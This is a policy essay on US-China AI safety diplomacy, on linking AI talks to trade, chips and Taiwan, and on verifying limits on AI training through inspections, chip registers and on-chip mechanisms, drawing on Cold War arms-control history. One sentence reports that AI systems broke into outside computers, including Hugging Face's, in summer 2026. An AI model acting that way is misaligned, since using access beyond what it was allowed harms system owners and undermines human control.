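In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. Nixon would ask Congress to give Soviet goods the tariff rates that most countries received, and Moscow would repay $722 million of wartime debt. But the Soviet government had just imposed an exit tax on emigrants with higher education, which fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny these rates and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

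The threat worked at first. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, and about 35,000 Jews left that year. In October 1974 Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters on what Moscow would do next, and Jackson told reporters that he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote to Kissinger that his government had made no such promise. Congress passed the amendment in December, along with a separate law that capped new credits at $300 million over four years. In January 1975 Moscow cancelled the trade agreement, and emigration fell to about 13,000 that year.

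Emigration later rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when Moscow wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, and fell below 1,000 by 1984. These changes seem to have followed US-Soviet relations more than the law. Defenders of the amendment can reply that it kept a reward available for Mikhail Gorbachev, who let very large numbers of Jews leave from 1989 and received a waiver in December 1990. But Congress did not release Russia from the amendment until 2012, two decades after the original complaint no longer applied.

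The amendment also applied to China. In 1993 Bill Clinton announced that the next annual waiver would depend on China's progress on human rights. Beijing conceded little, judging correctly that Washington did not want to lose the trade either. American exporters lobbied against the condition, and Clinton dropped it in May 1994.

### Reykjavik: Gorbachev unties his own package

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear arsenals and remove American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe. He would agree to these cuts only as a package, and only if Ronald Reagan confined work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the two men left without an agreement.

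Moscow had reason to want limits on missile defences before it cut its own long-range missiles, because a state with a working defence might strike first and then stop the weakened retaliation. Missile defence had much less to do with medium-range missiles in Europe, but Gorbachev made a deal on those depend on the same limits.

Soviet opinion soon moved against the package. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, told a Moscow forum in February 1987 that an opponent could defeat a space shield cheaply, so it was not worth delaying cuts over. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev also urged him to separate the issues in the package. Gorbachev did so on 28 February, for medium-range missiles only, and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Reagan that December. In September 1989 Moscow also stopped insisting on a missile-defence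 deal before long-range cuts, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed in July 1991.

The United States never deployed the shield, so Moscow lost little by giving up its demand. Russia linked arms cuts to missile defence again in 2000, when its parliament approved START II on condition that Washington kept the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States left that treaty anyway in June 2002. Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it, so the condition had helped to end the newer treaty.

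### The adapted conventional forces treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, set equal limits for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact on tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, with 20,000 tanks for each side. It also let both sides inspect each other's armies and receive regular data on them. The Warsaw Pact dissolved a few months later, and the treaty's members negotiated an adapted version with a ceiling for each country. Thirty governments signed it in Istanbul in November 1999.

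At the same summit Russia promised to withdraw its troops from Moldova by the end of 2002, to close two bases in Georgia by July 2001 and to negotiate over two others. NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept these promises. Russia ratified in 2004 and complained that NATO was inventing conditions. NATO's position had some merit, because the adapted treaty itself required a host country's consent to foreign troops, and Russia had made its promises as part of the same diplomacy.

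The pressure partly worked, and Russia had left its last two acknowledged bases in Georgia by the end of 2007. But it kept about 1,500 soldiers in Moldova's breakaway region of Transnistria, and Georgia disputed Russia's claim to have closed the base in Abkhazia. In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty, so NATO lost the inspections and data it had valued. Russia invaded Georgia eight months later and formally left the treaty in 2023, with its troops still in Transnistria.

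Russia might have suspended the treaty anyway. Vladimir Putin also objected to American missile-defence plans and to the absence of limits on the Baltic states, which had joined NATO without joining the treaty. In 2007 the United States proposed parallel steps, in which allies would begin ratifying the improved treaty as Russian troops left, but by then Moscow had little interest. NATO had delayed the improved treaty for eight years by the time Russia suspended the old one.

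### From tariffs to an AI dialogue

Dealings between the US and China in 2025 and 2026 began with punitive measures. China relied mainly on its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets, motors and missiles. It refines roughly 90% of the world's supply.

| Date | Trade and minerals | Chips and AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | US tariffs reach 145 per cent and Chinese ones 125 per cent; China requires licences for seven rare earths | US halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
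| May 2025 | Truce in Geneva cuts tariffs to 30 and 10 per cent for 90 days | US restricts software for designing chips |
| June–July 2025 | China agrees to speed up rare-earth licences | US lifts the software limits and allows H20 sales again |
| September–October 2025 | China announces much wider rare-earth controls | US extends its blacklist to companies' affiliates |
| November 2025 | After the leaders meet in Busan, both suspend their newest controls for a year | |
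| December 2025 | | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit charters a Board of Trade | China announces an AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | Washington summit extends the truce by two months | Both agree on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen summit promises an "action plan" | US tightens chip rules three days earlier; leaders discuss human control |

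Washington and Beijing did link separate issues in their 2025 exchanges. Washington relaxed controls on technology and Beijing relaxed controls on minerals, though each had imposed some of those controls only weeks before. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes similar mutual de-escalation in the following months, when Washington eased its rules for the H200 chip and Beijing suspended mineral controls.

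The United States and China handled AI safety separately from their other bargaining until 2026. The two governments held their first official AI dialogue on 14 May 2024, with foreign ministry officials leading the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* found very limited consensus and no agreement in the Chinese account. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went a little further in Lima that November, affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

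After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that Washington issued no similar statement at the time. The American view had changed by 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presents AI as one subject of that day's economic and trade talks. Bessent proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

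The Washington summit endorsed the idea four days later. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the new dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and the next exchange "will occur by November 2026". The fact sheet does not define "incident", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what each side would have to report. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the talks must not drift towards global governance.

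### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and a week later EconoTimes still listed the talks as due. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November. If their conversation was the promised exchange, as Yonhap had expected, the two governments met their deadline. But there is no public confirmation that the dialogue took place as Bessent had described it. Neither the Chinese accounts of the summit nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate session between officials or any exchange of testing methods.

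The two accounts also differ on what the leaders agreed. Bessent described a pledge to keep humans involved in major military operations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that AI must always remain under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but the Xinhua report does not mention military use or describe any agreement on human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, by Udinmwen (2026), notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

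The American and Chinese accounts differ even on the name of the technology. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's fuller Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), uses that term only for Trump's remarks, in a list of areas for cooperation that starts with farm products and energy. For Xi's remarks, which concern the technology's dangers, it uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Trump told NBC that "minimum guardrails" would be good but that he and Xi had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

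Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting in Shenzhen on the same day, but Russia is not part of the AI understanding. The resulting text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risks. None mentions AI. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three governments promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date, and China has long refused three-way talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller. The pledge on military AI, whatever its exact content, therefore leaves out one of the three largest nuclear powers.

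### What was AI traded against?

The AI incident channel came out of the same US-China negotiations as the tariff cuts and a Chinese plan to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028, but apparently very little was traded between these issues. Neither government has linked the deals, and each makes sense alone, since a country can want to hear about a runaway AI model regardless of what it is buying.

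The dates do not fit a hidden deal in which the United States traded chips for Chinese cooperation on AI, although chips are the most likely concession. Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, five months before the leaders agreed on any AI talks. He required a 25 per cent fee for the US government, and China promised nothing about AI safety in return. According to CSIS, Greer said the leaders did not discuss chip controls in Beijing in May. Washington then tightened its chip rules three days before Shenzhen, and it would have waited if it had been trading chips for cooperation.

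A looser exchange is harder to rule out. NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy group, observed in May that Trump had held back new export controls and delayed shows of support for Taiwan that would annoy Xi. This restraint may have made Beijing more willing to talk about all issues, including AI. Like the goodwill that Nixon hoped to build in 1969, such an exchange is hard to enforce because nobody can say exactly what the other side owes in return.

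The two governments have so far discussed AI safety alongside trade without exchanging commitments on one for concessions on the other. The main reason is probably that they have not agreed to any AI safety measure that requires a major sacrifice. A limit on AI training would require one, and someone would then have to offer concessions in return.

### Would the incident channel survive a broken truce?

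The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. NCAFP expected stability this year because both governments were using the pause to prepare for the next round. Washington is looking for rare earths outside China, and Beijing is looking for substitutes for American technology. Each will find it easier to break the truce as these efforts succeed.

The United States and China have a poor record of communicating in emergencies. American officials could not reach Chinese officials in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, as Lim and Kok recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled talks between military commanders and suspended cooperation on climate and drugs. It suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

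Those breaks followed a bombing or a quarrel over Taiwan. Tariffs have done less damage to security contacts. In early April 2025, as Trump announced his largest tariffs, American and Chinese officers were in Shanghai for their regular talks on safety at sea. The AI talks have also continued despite some friction. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, but Bessent and He still discussed AI twelve days later.

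Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides could set up an alert system without first trusting each other, as long as they recognised that they share vulnerabilities. The Cold War offers some support for this. The US navy secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed an agreement on incidents at sea in May 1972, and it stayed in force after détente ended and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Naval officers met almost every year to review collisions and near misses, and few politicians paid attention.

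The AI channel does not yet have that protection. Trade negotiators created it, and no officials other than He and Bessent are publicly responsible for continuing the dialogue. If the two stopped meeting, a telephone line might stay connected, but the people on either end would gradually lose track of whom to call and what the other side considered an incident. Bessent said, according to Reuters, that competition over AI would not affect the pledge on military decisions, but he did not say the same about a new trade war.

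### How Taiwan and chip controls could enter

Beijing could make cooperation on AI conditional on US concessions over Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. He called for cooperation on AI in the same remarks but did not link the two. If Washington approved the large arms package that the White House has been reviewing, Beijing could easily suspend the AI dialogue, as it did the nuclear talks in 2024.

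A US president could also offer to withhold arms from Taiwan in return for a limit on AI training. Trump's statement in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence was not a concession, since earlier presidents had said the same. Beijing would prefer him to say that he opposes it. A bigger concession, such as withholding arms, would conflict with a 1979 law that commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive arms, and with Reagan's 1982 assurance that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about the sales.

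The Republicans lost control of Congress in November, and it would probably object loudly. Senator Charles Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment", Reuters reported. Jackson and Vanik showed that legislators can attach conditions to a president's deal they distrust. The new Congress, which meets a week before the truce expires, could write conditions on Taiwan, forced labour or chip exports into law. A later president who wanted an AI agreement would then need votes in Congress to remove them.

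Relaxing chip controls looks like a more natural concession because the controls bear directly on AI, but its value to China has become uncertain. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), which opposed the sales, had already reported that Beijing would limit purchases. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If he is right, Beijing is refusing useful chips to avoid depending on a supplier that might cut it off, and a promise of more chips would have to come with some assurance that Washington would keep delivering them.

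China may want chipmaking machines even more than chips. The most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington would be bargaining with its allies' export controls. The United States has also already relaxed some of its technology controls in exchange for rare earths. Once it relaxes a control to keep minerals flowing, it can no longer offer that concession in exchange for a limit on AI training.

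Rare earths also complicate enforcement. If the two governments agreed that Washington would suspend chip deliveries when inspectors found a forbidden training run in China, Beijing could dispute a finding and delay rare earth export licences, a tactic it used in 2025. American carmakers would soon press the White House to accept the Chinese explanation. China could also delay licences if it suspected an American laboratory of a violation. The threat of losing chips or minerals might deter both sides from cheating, or it might turn a technical disagreement about one data centre into a trade war.

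### Keep AI safety separate, or put it in a package?

The argument for separation is strongest for the incident channel. Both sides gain from it and give up little, so neither needs a concession in return, and linking it to other issues only gives someone a reason to interrupt it. A warning matters most when relations are at their worst, which is when a linked channel would be most likely to close. The Reykjavik and conventional forces cases also support separation, because Moscow and NATO each delayed an agreement they wanted by insisting on a demand that the other side would not fully meet.

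Specialists can also keep working separately when politicians are quarrelling. An unofficial Chinese-American dialogue on AI and security, convened with Tsinghua University, held its 13th round in Dubai in November 2025, after a year of tariffs and mineral controls. According to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, more than 30 participants worked through cases and compared what each side means by "loss of control". Such groups cannot make commitments for a government, but they can prepare definitions that an official channel still lacks.

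People who favour a package can point to the contrast between the official dialogues of 2024 and 2026. The first was separate from trade and produced no agreement, while the second, run by officials with direct access to both presidents, produced a leaders' commitment within four months. This comparison overstates the effect of linkage, because much else had changed. Trump and Xi wanted good relations in 2026, and that summer AI systems had broken into outside computers, including those of the open-source platform Hugging Face. Still, trade talks give AI a regular place on the leaders' agenda, which it did not have before.

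A package deal becomes hard to avoid once an agreement demands real sacrifice. Washington believes it is ahead and does not want a limit on training, while Beijing has objected to measures that would stop it catching up. Holding separate talks on AI will not change either position. The 1971–72 deal on missile defence and offensive weapons is the better model here, because it joined two related subjects and gave each government what it cared about more. An AI equivalent might combine a training limit and a licensed supply of chips to monitored data centres in one text, with penalties that stop short of ending the whole agreement.

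The two approaches can run at the same time if the channel does not have to wait for the package. NATO's mistake with the conventional forces treaty was to let a working inspection system depend on progress towards a better one. Washington and Beijing could avoid this by signing a short memorandum on AI incidents that names duty officers, lists what each side must report and has no expiry date. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Putting the AI channel in a civilian cybersecurity office would be safer than adding AI incidents to that memorandum, because military contacts are the ones Beijing has most often cut off over Taiwan.

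## Checking compliance when allies hold the chips and the secrets

The United States and China could run a channel for reporting incidents without inspectors, because each side reports only what it chooses. A limit on training would need verification, meaning a way for each side to check that the other is complying. But anyone who can see enough of a data centre to rule out a forbidden training run will probably see secrets too, and in an Osaka data centre those could be American as well as Japanese.

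### Why inspection puts states off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals so seldom agree not to build weapons that they spend heavily on. Inspections can remove each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, but an inspector searching for banned weapons may also learn how many permitted ones a base holds, or how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

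Their model sets a minimum for openness. Suppose a government considers a secret project that succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, monitors detect it with probability τ. The government loses the benefits of the deal, *S*, in either case, because a successful project soon becomes known. Success is worth *G* and the attempt costs *k*. Leaving out the discount on future gains, cheating does not pay if

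*S* × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λ*G* − *k*

With invented figures of 10 for *S*, 0.2 for λ, 35 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the left side is 2 + 8τ and the right side is 6, so monitors must have at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting the project. If success were worth 45, they would need a 75 per cent chance. Monitors therefore need a better chance of detection when success is worth more, and a government that expects advanced AI to bring a decisive advantage would value success very highly.

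The highest chance of detection a country can safely allow depends on what else the inspectors would see. Suppose the United States could allow enough access for a 60 per cent chance. A deal would be possible if China required no more than that, and impossible if it required more. Allies have their own limits. If China required 50 per cent, but Japan could allow only 40 per cent because its data centres also hold the files of its armed forces, China and the United States could have a deal covering their own territory but none covering Japan.

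Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit this pattern fairly well. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did not need inspectors because spies and newspapers could see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. Its stocks of war material had run down, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried about what Germany would learn from inspections, but also about what France would learn. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and inspectors might have shown the French how little that promise was worth.

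In the 1990s, weapons inspectors in Iraq wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes, which also protected him from assassination. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspections even though it had ended its weapons programmes by 1996, and most American officials took this as a sign of guilt. An ally that kept inspectors away from its military computers could arouse the same suspicion.

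Coe and Vaynman's claim that a deal would always be possible without the trade-off is too strong for AI, because they treat arming as a pure cost. A frontier model earns money, so even perfect and harmless inspection might not persuade Washington to stop. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that both sides must be open to a bargain before anyone can usefully discuss how to check it. Coe and Vaynman recognise a version of the problem. Between the wars, a ban on making any motor vehicles would have been easy to check without inspectors, but it would have cost the civilian economy too much. A very low ceiling on all AI training would also be easy to check, but it too would cost the civilian economy too much.

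### Soviet inspectors in five allied countries

The INF Treaty of 1987 is the best evidence that negotiators can reduce the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets. In the second round of talks, it asked for permanent access to a single missile factory. A sensor at the gate would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

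The rules for ordinary visits followed the same idea. Inspectors could look only into spaces and containers large enough to hold a banned item, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. If they wanted a photograph, their escorts took it. The inspectors reported facts and left governments to judge whether the other side had complied.

The United States could not admit Soviet officers to Belgium or Italy on its own. Three days after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, it therefore concluded a separate agreement with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain. Each country had to approve the agreement under its own constitution. The text (*Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, et al.) balances duties against safeguards.

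| What the five allies accepted | What they kept |
|---|---|
| Visas within 25 days for the Soviet inspectors on an agreed list | The right to object to anyone with a criminal record or a past expulsion |
| Duty-free entry for inspection equipment | The right to examine each item with the Americans and impound anything unrelated to the inspection |
| Soviet teams at a site within nine hours of naming it | The choice of route, and a chance to put their own officials in the escort |
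| Inspections for 13 years | A veto over treaty changes that affected their rights or duties |

Only the United States was accountable to Moscow for its bases, so its allies took on no duties to the Soviet Union. The allies still had to set up new offices in their armed forces and ministries, with staff on call day and night. On 4 July 1988 Soviet inspectors began visiting sites in Europe, starting with two missile bases in West Germany. By the end of August they had carried out 31 inspections in the United States and the five allied countries. Moscow needed consent from its own allies too, because it kept missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

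This precedent covers less than an AI agreement would need. The sites in Europe were American bases, so most of the secrets there were American. Permanent monitoring, the most intrusive kind, took place only at factories in Utah and in the Russian town of Votkinsk. The treaty's inspections did not cover the destruction of West Germany's own Pershing 1A missiles, because Helmut Kohl had given them up in a separate promise. If Japan made a similar promise about its Noetra cluster, Beijing would probably want more proof than Moscow got, because a data centre can switch to a forbidden project overnight, while a destroyed missile cannot be used again.

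Nuclear missiles also have no civilian use, whereas Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe most technology as having both military and civilian applications. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports a proposal to draw on the INF experience by making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Engineers have not yet invented a way to check AI systems that is as simple as the sensor at the factory gate.

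### Euratom: allies who wanted their own inspectors

Euratom dates from 1957, a few months before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Kratzer notes. Euratom's inspectors may enter any place in the member states and have access to any data or person connected with nuclear material. Its penalties range from a published warning to taking the material away, according to NTI.

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections by the IAEA, Euratom's members without nuclear weapons did not want a second set of inspectors in their plants. They worried about industrial secrets and objected that France, their partner and competitor, would be exempt. Moscow objected that Euratom amounted to American allies inspecting one another. As a compromise, the treaty let states reach agreements with the IAEA as a group.

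Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but said they would ratify it only after reaching a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA, according to *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, by Fischer, an IAEA official. Negotiators started work in November 1971 and had a text in July 1972, after seven rounds. The parties signed the agreement in April 1973. The five countries ratified the treaty in May 1975, more than five years after it took effect.

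The settlement put what Fischer calls a "thin" layer of IAEA checks on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. When Euratom samples the material flowing through a fuel plant, the IAEA takes duplicates of some samples to test both the operator's figures and Euratom's. It also attends some of Euratom's inspections, and only observes where that is enough. A thin layer can work if the IAEA chooses its samples at random. Suppose a plant and its Euratom inspectors conspired to falsify five of 100 samples. If the IAEA chose 20 at random for its own analysis, it would have about a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. A plant that knew which samples the IAEA would take could falsify only the others.

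The years of delay did little harm, because none of the five was about to build a bomb. An AI agreement may not have as much time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind it. Developers stop advancing their models, but their stock of chips keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a secret restart would need to succeed. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. After two years, it would need 5.74 months.

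In Gan's main example, both countries would voluntarily keep the pause for 18.9 months. By then the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months, and deterring a secret restart would require more monitoring than either country would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan calls his figures illustrative, and his monitoring costs do not include exposed secrets. If a government needed a month to get an ally's consent before responding to a violation, the agreement would fail roughly four months earlier, judging by how fast the catch-up time falls in the model.

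### Ways to check an AI agreement

According to Baker and colleagues, verifiers must confirm that a state's declared data centres are doing what it says and that it has no large undeclared ones. Most proposals for doing this rely on six methods, each of which would require the agreement of at least one US ally or partner.

| Method | What it shows | How ready it is | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
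| Chip register | Where the chips are and who owns them | New chips soon; older ones are harder to trace | Taiwan, where factories make most of them, and every state that hosts them |
| Data centre inspection | Whether declared chips are still there and how they connect | Now, if inspectors can enter | The host state and, in practice, the owner's government |
| On-chip mechanisms | Where a chip is, or what work it has done | Mostly years away | The United States as designer, Taiwan as manufacturer and states that buy the chips |
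| Records of training runs | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Needs computers that both sides trust | The host state and the states whose companies' code inspectors would rerun |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects that staff know about | Now, with uncertain results | The state where the staff live |
| National intelligence | Possible undeclared sites | Now | None to collect it, but a partner's consent to share what it supplied |

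A register tracks chips from the factory onward. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to combine many small sites into one large training run. The register would have to cover Taiwan even if Beijing kept the island from signing. The IAEA has handled a similar problem for decades by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants under an agreement that includes the United States, although it does not recognise Taiwan as a state. An ally may still dislike a register for Britain's old reason, because the total would show how little computing capacity its armed forces had.

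Inspectors could start visiting data centres quickly, since they mainly need permission to enter, count the chips and install cameras. They could also check how the chips are connected. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry answers to users' questions but not the much heavier traffic of a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code or data, so this would probably be the easiest method for an ally with sensitive customers to accept. However, the slow connections would prevent all large training runs, a serious drawback for a country that wants its own models.

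On-chip mechanisms would let a chip provide information about itself, such as its location. The chip would answer coded messages from servers in known places, and the reply times would show the farthest it could be from each server. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip mechanisms could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but current chips are not secure enough against a determined government. External devices that read the traffic between chips or measure their power use may be easier to add to existing equipment. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of an added security processor in less than two years.

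States would also have to trust whoever made the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that each of two rival blocs supply its own security processor, and that the device lock if the processors' outputs differ. International staff would watch production and take apart a random sample of the devices. If they took apart one in 1,000, and 1,000 devices had been doctored, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one at that stage.

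This design assumes the members of each bloc trust one another. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc could hide flaws in a security processor to restrict the other bloc's chips. Since the Fable order of June 2026, a Japanese or French buyer could reasonably have the same worry about an American processor.

Verifiers could compare a data centre's training records with its total computing capacity. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for 6.8 million, 400,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden run that needed a million chip-hours, but three such centres could have shared it. Verifiers would test the records by rerunning a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted. This requires the developer's code and data, so a check on an American company renting chips in Osaka would need American as well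 as Japanese consent. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted facility "a tall order".

Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes can reveal things that technical monitoring misses, and they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues caution that their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The host state would also have to change its secrecy laws to protect whistleblowers, such as a South Korean engineer who reported an employer to a body that included Chinese officials.

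Intelligence agencies can check compliance without anyone's permission, and they have supported important agreements before. Coe and Vaynman largely credit better satellites for the success of the SALT talks, a few years after a similar proposal for a missile freeze failed in 1964. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think agencies probably know where most of them are. But to reassure China about Japan's compliance this way, the United States would have to spy on an ally and show a rival the results. If part of the evidence came from Dutch records of machine repairs, the Dutch would also have to agree.

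All six methods measure compute, which is only a rough guide to danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat, and that no comparable test can reliably predict what an AI system will do. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), governments could also misuse verification tools, and published research on the tools may help people evade them. Baker and colleagues would therefore limit checks to very large uses of compute and require several parties to approve any penalty.

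### An ally outside the agreement

Suppose a limit on training covers 80 per cent of the world's compute, including all the data centres in the United States and China. A forbidden project would need 8 per cent of the world's compute. One American ally outside the agreement holds 12 per cent, and the remaining 8 per cent is spread across many countries, none with more than 1 per cent.

The ally could run the project on two-thirds of its chips. An American company could also rent those chips to do work it had promised not to do at home. No other country outside the agreement could manage the project alone, and together they would need every chip they had. China would therefore insist on including this ally and might care little about the rest. Washington might want the ally included too, because it would not want a country it protects to overtake it.

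The question is how much of the ally's computing capacity inspectors would have to cover. Suppose American companies own 4 of its 12 points, domestic companies own 5, and the ally's government and armed forces own 3.

| Sites under inspection | Share of world compute left uninspected in the ally | Room for the forbidden project? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | Yes |
| American-owned | 8% | Yes, just enough |
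| American-owned and the ally's companies | 3% | No |
| All | 0% | No |

If inspectors followed the INF pattern and visited only the American-owned sites, the uninspected sites would have exactly enough compute for the project. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the ally's own companies too. They could skip its military sites, because a project that used all of those would still need another 5 per cent from at least five other countries. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar compromise. Coe and Vaynman observe that it provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

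The compromise would weaken with time. If world compute doubled, the same project would need only 4 per cent of it. If better algorithms then halved the requirement, the project would need 2 per cent, and the ally's military sites could run it if the ally had kept its share of world compute. The agreement would need a date for reviewing the exemption, and the ally would know from the start that it might lose the exemption.

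The ally would lose less computing through inclusion than through secrecy. It could keep using all its chips for ordinary work and would give up only the forbidden project, which it may never have wanted. But its banks and drug companies would have inspectors near their data, and some foreign customers would leave. If foreigners rented half of the 5 points that its companies own, and a fifth of those customers left, the companies would lose a tenth of their business. The government would also have to pay for escorts and legal changes, as the five countries did in 1988. It would have the best chance to ask for something in return before it signed, while China still refused to go ahead without the ally.

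### Who should inspect an ally?

Inspection by the rival would reassure Beijing most, because it would rely on its own people, but it would also be the option an ally feared most. A Chinese team in Japan could learn the layout of a data centre's power and cooling, which would be useful in a war. The INF safeguards, especially the escorts and equipment checks, would help. But the five European governments could object only to inspectors with a criminal record or a past expulsion, so a capable spy with a clean history could have entered. Japan would want a broader right of refusal, and China would then want the same right over American inspectors. Third countries would also have to accept such inspections. Malaysia, for example, might have to admit Americans to check data centres that Chinese developers rent.

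Inspection by the patron or other allies would keep most secrets inside the alliance. Beijing would object, as Moscow did to Euratom, that allies were inspecting one another. The patron would also have a motive to overlook an ally's violation. Allies would also object. American inspectors in a South Korean data centre would see the work of companies that compete with American ones, and Washington could use what it learned in the next trade dispute. Inspectors from a third ally, such as the Netherlands, would worry Seoul less, but few governments have staff who could do the job.

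A neutral body would have no ally to protect. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear sites, so such a body can work on a large scale. But Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides must believe that it is impartial and that their rival has not infiltrated it. The CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. A neutral AI body would also struggle to recruit, because most people who understand frontier training work for American or Chinese companies or hope to. Aarne and Petrie propose that people from each major bloc watch chip production together. Under this arrangement, smaller allies would probably have to let the American representative act for them.

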